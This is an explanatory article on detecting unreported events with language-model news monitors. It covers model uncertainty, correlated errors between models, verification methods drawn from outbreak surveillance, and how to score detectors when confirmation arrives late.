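But early evidence is often unclear. Suppose that at 7:05 a model reports an explosion in nine of 20 runs, a transformer failure in seven and a fire in four, for an entropy of about 1.5 bits. By 8:05, after forty more posts, all 20 runs report an explosion and the entropy is zero. A monitor that rejected everything above 1 bit would have issued the flag only after much of the lead time had passed. It is better to treat high entropy at 7:05 as a reason to find out more.

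Jung and Gonen provide some evidence that models confuse rare things with nonexistent ones. They compared how often models declined to answer questions about invented names and about real names that appeared no more than 15 times in the document collection. Across 64 combinations of model, prompt and question set, the two rates correlated at 0.78, compared with 0.31 for invented and common names. Models that often decline to answer about invented names therefore tend to do the same for obscure real ones. The correlation compares overall rates, so a model might still be able to tell an individual rare name from an invented one. ChatGPT flatly denied the raid that captured Maduro, which shows how the same confusion can affect a real event.

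None of these experiments gave a model early evidence of a true event, recorded its uncertainty before the news broke, and compared the result with false flags. The post-cutoff questions from Şenol and colleagues come closest, but those events were already public and the models had no evidence about them, so declining was the right response. An editor therefore can't use the AUROC figures in the table above to estimate how many early signals a given score threshold would discard. Until someone measures that, it seems safer to compare a flag's score with the scores of earlier flags about the same kind of event, so that rarity affects both equally.

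### Does a new statement have to be a hallucination?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, say that a model innovates when it produces statements absent from its training data. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates, which might seem to rule out early signals.

In their framework, the facts are the statements in a source such as Wikipedia, which contains at most *K* different statements. Anything else a model writes is by definition a hallucination. The model trains on a sample from the source. The proof assumes that facts are rare among all possible statements and that, given the training data, every statement the model has not seen is equally likely to be a fact.

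If there are *U* unseen statements and at most *K* of them are facts, each has at most a *K*/*U* chance of being a fact. A model that can produce even one unseen statement can therefore produce a false one with high probability:

probability that the model hallucinates ≥ 1 − *K*/*U*

With 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, this is at least 99.9%. The converse also holds, because a model that only repeats its training data can't hallucinate if that data is all factual. With the same numbers, there is also at least a 95% chance that 98% or more of the model's new output is false.

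This warning is reasonable for a model with no live input, which has little basis for choosing among all the things that could have happened today. It does not apply to a monitor that reads relevant posts. The framework has no prompt, or the same prompt every time, and live evidence breaks its assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely. Once several residents have posted photographs of a fallen bridge, "the bridge has collapsed" is far more likely to be true than an unseen statement picked at random.

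Das and Srivastava also consider a weaker assumption, under which an unseen statement can be up to *r* times as likely to be a fact as the average one. Its chance of being true is then at most *r* × *K*/*U*. If the evidence made one statement 900 times as likely as average, that limit would be 90% in the example, and the theorem would no longer give a reason to reject the statement.

The researchers write that their conclusions would hold in more realistic settings. This is plausible if they mean models will keep making some errors, but not if they mean nearly everything new is false. Their definition of a fact is also unsuitable for early signals. If the source is the news published so far, a true claim about an unreported event counts as a hallucination, which is the same mistake a corroboration check makes.

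### Asking a second model

If one model's confidence is unreliable, an editor might ask another model to check the flag. How much the second opinion is worth depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

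Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims are accepted by both. Using one kind of probe on 15 open models, the researchers found an average correlation of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family. With a correlation of 0.26, the share accepted by both rises to 3.3%.

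Correlated errors greatly reduce the value of the second opinion. Suppose the first model's flag has a 9% chance of being true, and the second model accepts 90% of true flags. If their errors were independent, the second model's agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 9 and raise the probability to 47%. With the correlation, the second model accepts 33% of the first model's false flags, so the ratio is only 2.7 and the probability rises to 21%.

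Choosing a model from another company does little to reduce false agreement. With one kind of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found false agreement on 9.8% of false claims for models in the same family and 8.9% for models in different families. With another kind, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more than whether they shared a family. Reading the models' activations instead of their written answers cut false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

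*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. The wrong answers of more accurate models matched more often, even when different companies had made the models.

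Adding models gives diminishing returns. If all pairs in a panel of *k* models have the same error correlation *ρ*, the panel is worth about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, so the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

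A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority did not always choose it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different small models' errors on numerical estimates had correlations of about 0.64 to 0.67, so averaging several models' guesses at a death toll may also leave much of the error in place.

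Some evidence points the other way. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 17 models were all wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, but on 130 hard science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that error only 9.6% of the time. Their questions were open-ended, which leaves more room for different mistakes than four-option multiple choice. They also trained a probe on a second model's activations as it read the first model's answer. Combining it with a probe on the first model raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

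If the second model can only accept or reject a flag, two models that are wrong about it will always give the same answer. An editor will learn more by giving the second model the original posts without the flag and asking what they report. If its answer includes the same plant, time and type of event, the first model probably did not invent those details.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that works without knowing the correct answer. An editor asks each model separately about two opposite claims, such as "the bridge is standing" and "the bridge has collapsed". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models do this, the editor can be sure they share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

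A second model cannot correct a false source either. If both models read the same invented post, their agreement is evidence only that they read it correctly.

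## How can a flag be checked before the news arrives?

A call to the Northgate plant can show that a post was invented, even if every model read it correctly. Calling is a form of active verification, which means looking for new evidence about a flag instead of waiting for a news report.

Public health agencies check unconfirmed reports every day, because much of what they hear about outbreaks starts as rumour. Rotureau, Barboza and colleagues (2007), in *International Epidemic Intelligence at the Institut de Veille Sanitaire, France*, reviewed 200 health events that the French public health institute had confirmed and published in 2006. They identified the first source of 176, and 60% of those came from informal sources that needed extensive checking. If the institute had ignored unconfirmed reports, it would have learned of those events later or not at all.

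### From raw signal to response

Outbreak teams check a report in several stages and ask a different question at each. *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations* (Baertlein, Dubad and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran in Doolo zone in eastern Ethiopia, where many people herd livestock and few live near a clinic. Trained local informants phoned MSF once a week, or immediately in an emergency, and staff also collected reports in the tea rooms where people meet. The table shows what happened to two years of reports.

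| Stage | Question | Number that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Has someone reported a possible acute health risk? | 1,010 |
| Triage | Does the report meet basic criteria, such as a number of cases? | 265 passed |
| Verification | Did it happen? | 168 confirmed events |
| Risk assessment | Does it need a response? | 119 assessed, 58 did |
| Response | Can MSF act on it? | 29 |

To verify the signal, an epidemiologist compared it with case definitions and decided whether it was real, was false or needed more information. A need for more information led to phone calls to informants and outreach workers, and then another decision. If the event was judged real, a team visited the local health facility, the community's elders and five to ten households around the suspected cases.

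In this system, "unverified" therefore means that someone still has work to do on a report, and it does not count against the report. A news monitor could handle its flags the same way. The Northgate flag would be marked unverified from 7:05 am, and a named person would have to call the plant by a set time.

Verification was fast even in a region with poor access to services. In Baertlein and colleagues' data, 81% of the signals that staff verified took no more than 24 hours to verify. But staff assessed the risk of only about 40% of events within 48 hours, and the median time from an informant's report to a response was nine days, mostly because of security problems and limited resources. These figures are unusually relevant to unreported events because about nine in ten signals came from people in the communities rather than the media.

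Signals given a working status can be forgotten. MSF never finished following up 64 of the 265 signals that passed triage. Staff also kept incomplete records of why they had dropped the other 745, so no one can tell how many of those were real events.

Nigeria's national system had a similar problem on a larger scale. It relied mainly on Tatafo, a program that searched the internet for terms related to 41 diseases, including slang and pidgin English. In *Evaluation of National Event-Based Surveillance, Nigeria, 2016–2018*, Beebeejaun, Elston and colleagues (2021) counted 43,631 raw signals over ten months. Staff escalated 138 of them to senior officers, typically within a day, and recorded 63 as verified events, including 25 outbreaks of Lassa fever and 13 of cholera. That is about 693 raw signals per verified event, although many signals were repeated mentions of the same outbreak.

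The logs record a follow-up for only 72 of the 138 escalated signals, and 63 of those 72 turned out to be real. The other 66 have no recorded outcome, so they can't be assumed false. The precision of the escalated signals was therefore between 46%, if all 66 were false, and 93%, if all were real. Beebeejaun and colleagues' observations suggest that officers investigated most of the 66 but didn't write it down.

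Messages to the agency's call centre yielded far more escalated signals per item than the Tatafo web search. The call centre logged only 92 relevant messages in 20 months, compared with 69,722 items from Tatafo, yet each source supplied about 60 of the 138 escalated signals. Someone who phones to report a strange illness has already done some of the triage.

### Asking people near the event

EpiCore, a network that began operating in 2016, sends questions to health professionals near a suspected outbreak. *Using EpiCore to Enable Rapid Verification of Potential Health Threats* (Divi, Mantero and colleagues, 2024) reports that it has more than 3,300 volunteers in 161 countries. Each volunteer needs at least two qualifications from a list that includes a health degree, a professional licence and three years' experience. A surveillance organisation that has spotted a possible outbreak chooses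 which area's members to ask, and includes the whole country or region if few members are nearby.

Members cannot see one another's answers. This is meant to protect their privacy, but it also stops the second person from simply agreeing with the first. The answers still may not be fully independent, because several members may be quoting the same health ministry.

From 2018 to 2022, organisations sent 622 requests through EpiCore. They received a response to 398 (64%) and classed 247 as verified, which is 62% of the requests with a response and 40% of all requests. "Verified" has a different meaning here than in Ethiopia and Nigeria. It covers both reports that the answers confirmed and those they showed to be false alarms. Divi and colleagues don't say how many were in each group, so the 247 cannot be used to estimate how often the original reports were true.

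Of the requests that got an answer, 84% got the first one within 24 hours, and the median wait was between 1.6 and 5.2 hours, depending on the year. Reaching a verdict could take longer. The share of answered requests that ended in a verdict rose from 51% in 2018 to 85% in 2022, while the number of requests fell from 205 to 48. The share may have risen because the organisations became more selective about what to ask.

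EpiCore's best-known request concerned Wuhan. On 31 December 2019, local media reported that health authorities there were investigating an unexplained respiratory disease in at least 27 people. EpiCore sent the request to 36 members near the city, and the first to reply confirmed within seven hours that the outbreak was real. On 2 January, members wrote that the local authorities suspected a coronavirus that could cross between species. Over the following days, members described about 60 pneumonia cases at one hospital and at least 15 laboratory diagnoses of a new strain, and on 10 January they reported the first cases in another city.

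In November 2021, a rash spread among fishermen in Senegal, and EpiCore members answered within a day that the cause was probably environmental and not an infection. Local media had already reported this event too, so EpiCore didn't discover either event. A corroboration check would have accepted both, including the false alarm. The members added an explanation for the rash and a stream of unpublished details about the other event.

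Another request shows that a true report can still mislead. In 2018 MSF heard of deaths in a village in Mali from an unknown disease that caused burning pain and swelling in the legs, then blackened skin. EpiCore members confirmed the deaths and shared a local investigation that attributed them to severe malnutrition caused by a food shortage. A flag reading "unknown disease kills several in Mali" would have been true, but anyone who took it to mean an infectious outbreak would have sent the wrong kind of help.

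In South Sudan in 2020, three people died suddenly after bleeding symptoms that raised fears of Ebola. Members confirmed the deaths and explained that the three were buried before a response team could collect samples. Three living patients with similar symptoms tested negative for Ebola and related viruses. These results made Ebola much less likely, and the published summary included them along with the fact that the three who died had not been tested.

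### Choosing a useful check

A good check gives very different results depending on whether the flag is true. It also needs to draw on something other than the posts or documents the model read, and to finish while an early warning still has value. The best choice depends on the event:

| Flag | First check | Usual wait | What a negative result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Readings from nearby seismometers | Minutes | Strong evidence against a damaging earthquake, if the stations are working |
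| Factory fire | Call to a business with a view of the site | Minutes | Some evidence against, unless the fire is small or indoors |
| Outbreak | Question to a doctor at the nearest hospital | Hours | Weak evidence against, since early patients may have gone elsewhere |

Seismometers are close to an ideal check because they measure shaking directly, regardless of what people post. But they can only check whether the ground shook. For a flag about a collapsed building, like the high-rise in Bangkok, calling a hotel across the street would be better.

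For the factory fire, the company's press office is an obvious place to call, but it may deny the fire whether or not it happened. Suppose that in the first half hour it denies 90% of real fires and 99% of false ones. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, so it should barely lower the editor's estimate that the fire is real. An admission has a ratio of 0.10/0.01, or 10. The call is therefore worth making, as long as the editor decides beforehand not to dismiss the flag because of a denial.

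An outbreak is harder to check because the most decisive check, a laboratory test, can take days. A doctor can describe patients the same day, while the test is under way. The wording of a question affects people's answers as well as models'. "What have you been seeing this week?" is better than "Do you have cases of Ebola?", which suggests an answer and might start a rumour.

### Combining two checks

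Suppose a model flags a factory fire and, based on past experience, the odds that the fire is real are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. An editor calls a shopkeeper across the road, who reports thick smoke over the site. If a shopkeeper would report this for 80% of real fires and 10% of false flags, the likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 8 to 10, a probability of about 44%.

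The editor then checks the fire service's public log and finds that two engines have gone to the address. As in the chemical-plant example, such an entry has a likelihood ratio of 12 (60%/5%), so the odds become 96 to 10, a probability of 91%. An empty log would have had a ratio of 0.42 (40%/95%) and lowered the probability from 44% to 25%.

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the checks are independent once the truth about the fire is fixed. In general, the second ratio has to take the first result into account:

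posterior odds = prior odds × LR(first result) × LR(second result, given the first)

Now suppose the engines went out because the shopkeeper called the fire service, which sends engines to every such call. Given the shopkeeper's report, the log entry would have appeared whether or not there was a fire, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 8 to 10. If the shopkeeper never looked outside and only repeated the post that the model had read, neither check adds any evidence.

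| Where the evidence came from | Odds after both checks | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper saw smoke, and someone else called the fire service | 96 to 10 | 91% |
| Shopkeeper saw smoke and made the call | 8 to 10 | 44% |
| Shopkeeper repeated the model's source and made the call | 1 to 10 | 9% |

The editor would have the same two notes in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, the editor has to ask the shopkeeper "Can you see it yourself?" and "Did you call anyone?". Checks can also be wrong for the same reason even when nobody has copied anyone. For example, a cloud of steam could mislead both the shopkeeper and a passing driver who calls the fire service. A report from the crew at the gate would be much better evidence than one from a third person who saw the cloud from a distance.

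### Sentinel

Sentinel is a small nonprofit that watches for signs of global catastrophes. *Eye of Sauron*, by NunoSempere, describes the software it uses. The software collects items from sources such as Google News, Wikipedia's current events page and a Chinese military news site. Sentinel says it takes in millions of news items a week. Language models pick out items about events that could kill more than a million people, or about precursors to such events. The software groups related items, a person reviews them, and human forecasters discuss and judge the results.

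The first version of Sentinel's system emailed forecasters whatever a model flagged as urgent. In *History and origins of the Sentinel project*, Nuño writes that this was "overwhelming" until the team improved it. In *Sentinel*, a request for funding, rai and NunoSempere (2025) write that Sentinel employed five part-time forecasters by November 2025 and wanted to monitor about 100,000 Reddit forums. A shallow reading of each forum would cost around 50 cents, or about $50,000 for one pass, but they were finding that a cheap model could do the first pass and leave only the promising material to more expensive ones.

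Sentinel publishes most of its material after the news has broken. The weekly roundup by Sempere (2026) from 20 April links to outlets such as the BBC and AP for most of its facts, then adds the forecasters' estimates of what will happen next. Its value lies in choosing and interpreting existing reports. Sentinel also publishes the output of the Twitter and Reddit monitors, which are closer to early detection. As an example of what such monitoring could look for, rai and NunoSempere link to an online discussion of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, in Cuba.

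The team reports accuracy only for its forecasts, which have a Brier score of 0.1777. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. The team says it is unclear what to compare its score with, because it doesn't select questions by difficulty. It gives no precision, sensitivity or lead time for the language-model filter, so an outsider can't tell how many real warnings the models discarded before any forecaster saw them.

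Some individual forecasts can be checked. In February 2026, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 38% chance that the United States would strike Iran by 8 March, 66% by the end of March and 79% by the end of June. By 20 April the roundup was covering a US-Iran war, so the June forecast had correctly put the chance of a strike above 50%. In late 2025, Sentinel had put the chance of a US airstrike on Venezuelan soil before December at 52%, down from 61% a week earlier. The raid that captured Maduro came on 3 January, about a month after that deadline. Two forecasts are very weak evidence of a team's accuracy, especially when one is a 52% forecast, which fits either outcome about equally well.

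Nuño also writes that the team had advance warning of Iranian strikes on Israel, a week and a day beforehand. This is Sentinel's own claim, and Nuño doesn't reproduce the warnings or say how many similar ones were false alarms. A warning a week ahead would have been a prediction rather than an early signal, since the strikes had not begun. The emergency team met during and after the strikes but took no action as a result, so even a correct warning did not help anyone outside the team.

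### The costs of checking

The most obvious drawback of checking flags is the time it takes reviewers. In 2006, staff at the French institute screened 500 to 2,000 media reports a day from a single automated feed. Language models can now do most of that reading, but somebody still has to make the calls. If each check takes 20 minutes, the eleven daily flags in the earlier example would take less than four hours. A monitor with the hospital study's false-alarm rate would produce over 300 flags a day, and checking them would take about 100 hours, or more than twelve people working full-time.

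It makes sense to start with the check that changes the odds most per minute spent, and to stop once the flag is either likely enough to act on or too unlikely to pursue. Manual news searches in Nigeria were inefficient by this standard. They took up a lot of staff time, some of it outside working hours, but accounted for only two of the 138 escalated signals.

Asking about a false rumour can do harm. Divi and colleagues warn that false alarms from detection systems may spread rumours and overwhelm the people who investigate them. An editor who calls ten shops to ask whether the chemical plant has exploded may prompt ten new posts about an explosion, which the monitor would treat as fresh evidence. To limit this, the editor can ask one or two people an open question in private, and note the time of the first call so that colleagues can treat later posts with suspicion.

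Frequent checks also use up goodwill. Baertlein and colleagues found in discussions with communities in Doolo zone that people expected something in return for each report. They had reported sick camels, for instance, but MSF could not deal with animal diseases, and the lack of response made the system less acceptable to them. A shopkeeper who gets a call about a nonexistent fire every week will probably stop answering, and may then miss a call about a real one.

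In some places there is nobody to ask. EpiCore has no members in several parts of the world, and 224 of its 622 requests received no response. The platform automatically closes unanswered requests after seven days, which keeps the list manageable but is not evidence that the reports were false. Nigeria's software searched only in English, in a country with more than 520 languages, and found no signals from two states in 20 months, which Beebeejaun and colleagues suspect was due to a fault in the search settings.

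A flag from a place like that may stay unresolved for weeks. The editor can schedule another attempt, or mark the flag as unverified and pass it to an aid organisation with staff in the area.

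## How should a detector be scored when the truth arrives late?

An unresolved flag doesn't yet show how good the monitor is. Counting it as false makes the monitor look worse than it is, while leaving it out limits the score to flags that someone has confirmed or refuted. Testing on past events avoids the wait, but the model's training data may include how those events turned out.

### Running the test live

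The cleanest test follows the monitor live. The evaluator keeps a log that people can add to but not edit, and enters each flag as soon as the model issues it. An entry for the Northgate flag might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Explosion at the Northgate chemical plant |
| Time of flag | 7:05 am, 3 March |
| Evidence | Saved copies of the two posts and the outage log |
| What would match | An explosion inside the plant's fence that began between 6:00 and 7:05 am on 3 March |
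| Deadline | 17 March |
| Status | Unresolved |

The log has to include the flags that the editor discarded, or the monitor's worst mistakes will be left out of its score. It also has to include the model's version and settings, because if the model changes halfway through, the results from before and after the change belong to separate tests.

The evaluator should write the matching rule before anyone knows the outcome, because afterwards it is too easy to accept a transformer fire at Northgate, or an explosion at some other plant, as close enough. The time window is often the hardest part of the rule to set. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks*, which describes a system that uses data from Brazilian clinics, links a warning to an outbreak only if the warning comes during the outbreak or within four weeks of it. A warning outside that window may have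 had nothing to do with the outbreak. A flag means that something has already happened or is under way, so an event that begins after the flag can't match it, however soon it follows.

At the deadline, the evaluator marks each flag as confirmed, refuted or unresolved. A flag is confirmed if independent evidence shows an event that fits the rule. It is refuted if positive evidence, such as an inspector's visit to the plant, shows that no such event took place. All other flags stay unresolved, including those for which a search found nothing.

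Confirmed flags need a second check to remove chance matches like the Littler alert. The evaluator compares each flag with the saved posts and counts it as an early signal only if the posts support it and the flag came before the first published report. Ideally, the evaluator doesn't know how confident the model was.

Measuring sensitivity also requires a list of actual events from a source independent of the monitor, such as the fire service's records. Where no list exists, an evaluator can plant artificial signals and count how many the monitor finds. *AI-driven early infectious disease detection in Dutch primary care* did this with a system that looks for unusual clusters in family doctors' notes. A monitor may find planted signals more easily than real ones, though, because they are only as realistic as their designer can make them.

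### How tests on past events leak the answer

Serious events are rare, so a live test may need months to collect enough of them, while replaying old posts takes an afternoon. But later information can get into the replay through the model's training data or the pages it retrieves.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the first problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions. Some had resolved before every model's training cutoff, and the others resolved after every cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, a date before any of the outcomes. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap in their Brier scores.

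Reading the models' reasoning did little to reveal the leak. Among the models trained specifically to reason, 98.8% of explanations mentioned nothing after the stated date, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 compared with 0.067).

To check whether the older questions were easier, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered and GPT-5.1's did not. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions too recent for either model's training data, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 versus 0.21), so its advantage on the 2024 questions probably came from knowing the answers.

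The remedy is to test a model only on events from after its cutoff, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does. The evaluator has to establish the real cutoff first, because the date Grok-4 gave for its own cutoff in *LLMLagBench* was off by a year. The newest models have the fewest past events that meet this requirement.

#### Old pages with new information

A model with search can also find the answer on a page that appears to predate the event. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for information on 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, limiting each search to pages from before the day the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that day, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. On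 DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. A language model scored the pages, and its scores exactly matched those of human annotators on 76% of a sample of 134 pages.

Some pages had changed since their publication date. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023, and a page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Some old articles had newer sidebars, such as a 2016 article that appeared beside a snippet about a launch in December 2023. A page could also reveal that an event hadn't happened. For a 2021 question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search found a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 that listed no war.

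These leaks accounted for nearly all the apparent forecasting skill in the experiment. On 93 questions from 2025, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 with clean pages, barely better than answering 50% every time. With the pages that leaked most, its score improved to 0.108.

A search engine's ranking can leak information about later events even if every page is unchanged. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "wuhan" limited to articles from before the COVID-19 pandemic. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only later. Replaying old posts in order of popularity would cause the same problem, because posts about events that turned out to matter will have collected more shares.

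El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching stored copies of the web with a reliable date on each copy, though they did not test this themselves. *OracleProto* (2026) removes search results that contain later information. This greatly reduces leaks, but an audit of 10,000 of the remaining results still found them in 1.37%. If a test case uses 50 results and the leaks are independent, about half of cases will contain at least one. Many of those leaks may be irrelevant to the question, so an evaluator should read the results behind any surprisingly good answer.

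An archive of social media posts also lacks any posts that people deleted before it was collected. People probably delete false rumours more often than true reports, so an archive collected a year later would contain fewer of the posts that mislead a monitor, and would make the monitor look more precise than it is.

### Reference standards with dates

Drug safety researchers have worked on this problem for longer. After a drug goes on sale, regulators collect reports of suspected side effects, and statistical programs flag drugs and effects that appear together unusually often. Researchers used to test these programs on side effects that doctors already knew about. In *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014) argue that such tests can mislead, because publicity may change how often people report an effect or prescribe the drug, and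 the program may then detect the results of that publicity.

Their alternative dates each side effect by the month in 2013 when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved adding it to a drug's label. They began with 975 label changes and applied ten rules to remove those that were not really new or would be hard to test. After merging closely related effects, they had 62 drug–effect pairs. For comparison, they paired the same drugs and effects at random and kept 75 combinations that the labels did not list. The full set covers 44 drugs and 38 effects.

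One of the 62 pairs links olmesartan, a blood-pressure drug, to a severe bowel disorder that appeared on its label in July 2013. To test a program, an evaluator gives it only the reports that existed at each earlier date. If the program first flags the pair using data up to March 2012, it is 16 months ahead of the label.

A regulator decides when a label changes, so part of that lead may reflect how long the regulator took. The 75 comparison pairs are also uncertain, since an effect missing from a label today may appear on one later. Harpaz and colleagues could have strengthened the 62 positive pairs with evidence from medical journals, but the pairs would then have been an unfair test of any program that reads those journals. For the same reason, the evaluator of a news monitor should avoid confirming its flags with posts the monitor read.

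Coste, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators*, illustrate how much the dates matter. They searched British patient records for side effects of antibiotics by comparing the weeks after a prescription with other periods for the same patient. In records from 1997 and 1998, the method flagged 14 side effects that are on today's labels. Nine were already on the labels at the time, so only five were early.

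Two of the five early detections were tinnitus with erythromycin and cellulitis (a skin infection) with clarithromycin. The researchers warn that cellulitis is very prone to a bias in which the reason for the prescription, rather than the drug, explains the diagnosis. A patient with an early skin infection may get an antibiotic first and the diagnosis a week later. The later label change makes the cellulitis result look like an early signal, but the match could be due to chance.

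#### Two successors from 2026

In *Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2026) built a newer dated set from label updates for 69 drugs that the FDA approved in 2015 and 2016. They used it to test a method that pools reports of similar effects, such as swelling of the eyelid and swelling around the eye, which the standard method treats separately. The new method found true side effects more than five months earlier.

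A program that flags more readily will usually flag earlier too, so the researchers also varied the thresholds:

| Method | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, usual threshold | 50.1% | 16.1% |
| New, usual threshold | 57.0% | 14.5% |
| New, stricter threshold | 51.4% | 16.4% |
| Standard, looser threshold | 55.6% | 14.2% |

At the stricter threshold, the new method is slightly better than the standard one on both measures. Loosening the standard method did not make it detect side effects as early as the new one, so the improvement doesn't come only from flagging more. The improvement is small at equal precision, however. All these precision figures depend on drug labels, because a real side effect can't count as correct until a regulator adds it to a label.

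*Early Detection Intervals for Evaluating Event-Based Surveillance System* (Shen, AbdelMalik and colleagues, 2026) estimated when a useful warning about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 could have come in each of 117 countries. Each country's interval runs from the earliest genetic evidence of Omicron there until routine case counts show a rise. An alert before the interval probably concerned something else, and an alert after it added little. The intervals ranged from 7 to 66 days, with a median of 28, so using the same window for every country would misclassify some alerts.

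The start dates are uncertain. In countries with more than one source of genetic evidence, their dates typically differed by about two weeks. Low-income countries had shorter intervals (median 16 days), but Shen and colleagues suspect that limited genetic testing found the variant late there. A correct alert from such a country could come before the recorded start and be counted as a mistake.

### Three evaluations of outbreak monitors

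Public health agencies have also tested monitors in their daily work. *Web monitoring of emerging animal infectious diseases* (Arsevska, Valentin and colleagues, 2018) evaluated PADI-web, a French program that searches English-language Google News for animal diseases. Two later papers evaluated Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a platform that the World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Commission developed to collect news and other public reports. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) studied its use in Germany, and *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied its use in South Korea.

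| | PADI-web | EIOS in Germany | EIOS in South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January–June 2016 | Two weeks in July 2023 | June–October 2023 |
| Output | 1,065 signals | 15 relevant signals in 1,138 articles | 425 events from 99,945 items |
| Sensitivity | 19–64%, depending on the disease | 75% | Not measured |
| Timeliness | On average 2 days after official notice for African swine fever and 12 for foot-and-mouth disease | Median of half a day behind a much wider search | Eight events 5–41 days before WHO posted them |

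The PADI-web study compared signals with official outbreak records. If a signal contained relevant information about the spread of a disease but the records could not confirm it, the researchers put it in a separate "alert" category. Only five of PADI-web's 1,065 signals were alerts, so the category made little difference to the totals, but it kept those five from counting as mistakes. ProMED, an older service in which people check signals before publishing them, similarly adds a request for information to those it can't verify.

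Two of the five alerts concerned bluetongue, a disease of sheep and cattle, in Georgia. The government had officially reported its first outbreak in January 2016, then ruled the disease out later that month. An evaluator who closed the case after the first official notice would have recorded a confirmed early detection of an outbreak that never happened. It therefore helps to date each change of status in the log and allow for reversals.

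PADI-web's precision depends on what counts as correct. The researchers judged 575 of the signals (54%) relevant, but many of these concerned prevention or other diseases. Only 153 (14%) related to new outbreaks on record for those months. For African swine fever, all 92 irrelevant signals had the wrong location. A matching rule that checked only the disease and the date could have accepted some of them.

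In Germany, an officer screened the institute's usual 56 sources for two weeks while an evaluator screened more than 1,000. Of the 20 signals the team reported in that time, the usual sources contained 15 and the wider search contained 16. The wider search meant screening 35,546 articles instead of 1,138, so the number of relevant signals per 1,000 articles fell from 13.2 to 0.5. These rates measure reading workload, not the precision of flags, because nobody had claimed that each article reported an event.

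The 20 signals were the ones the team had noticed and chosen to report, so an outbreak that everyone missed would not lower the 75% sensitivity. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the true sensitivity may be lower. With so few signals, it could plausibly lie anywhere from 53% to 88%. They also found that 21 of the 56 sources had stopped supplying articles, though the platform still listed 16 of those as active. When a monitor loses a third of its inputs this way, the resulting drop in reports can be mistaken for a drop in events.

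The Korean agency's eight early detections came an average of 20 days before WHO posted the events, but most of what EIOS collects is already public, and some of the eight came from media articles. That lead over WHO is useful, but it isn't a lead over the first published report. The agency learned of seven other events from WHO itself. It did not classify five others as events, though WHO had posted them. It did not measure how many outbreaks it had missed altogether.

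### Correcting precision for delay

In the earlier example of 1,100 flags, 100 were true and news reports had confirmed 77 of them after two weeks. An evaluator who counts the other 1,023 flags as false gets a precision of 77/1,100, or 7.0%, when the true figure is 9.1%.

Dropping the unresolved flags is worse. Suppose that by then inspectors or reporters have disproved only 50 of the false ones. The precision among resolved flags would be 77 out of 127, or 61%.

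The delay can be corrected if the evaluator knows *q*(*t*), the share of true flags that reach the news within time *t*:

estimated precision = confirmed flags ÷ (all flags × *q*(*t*))

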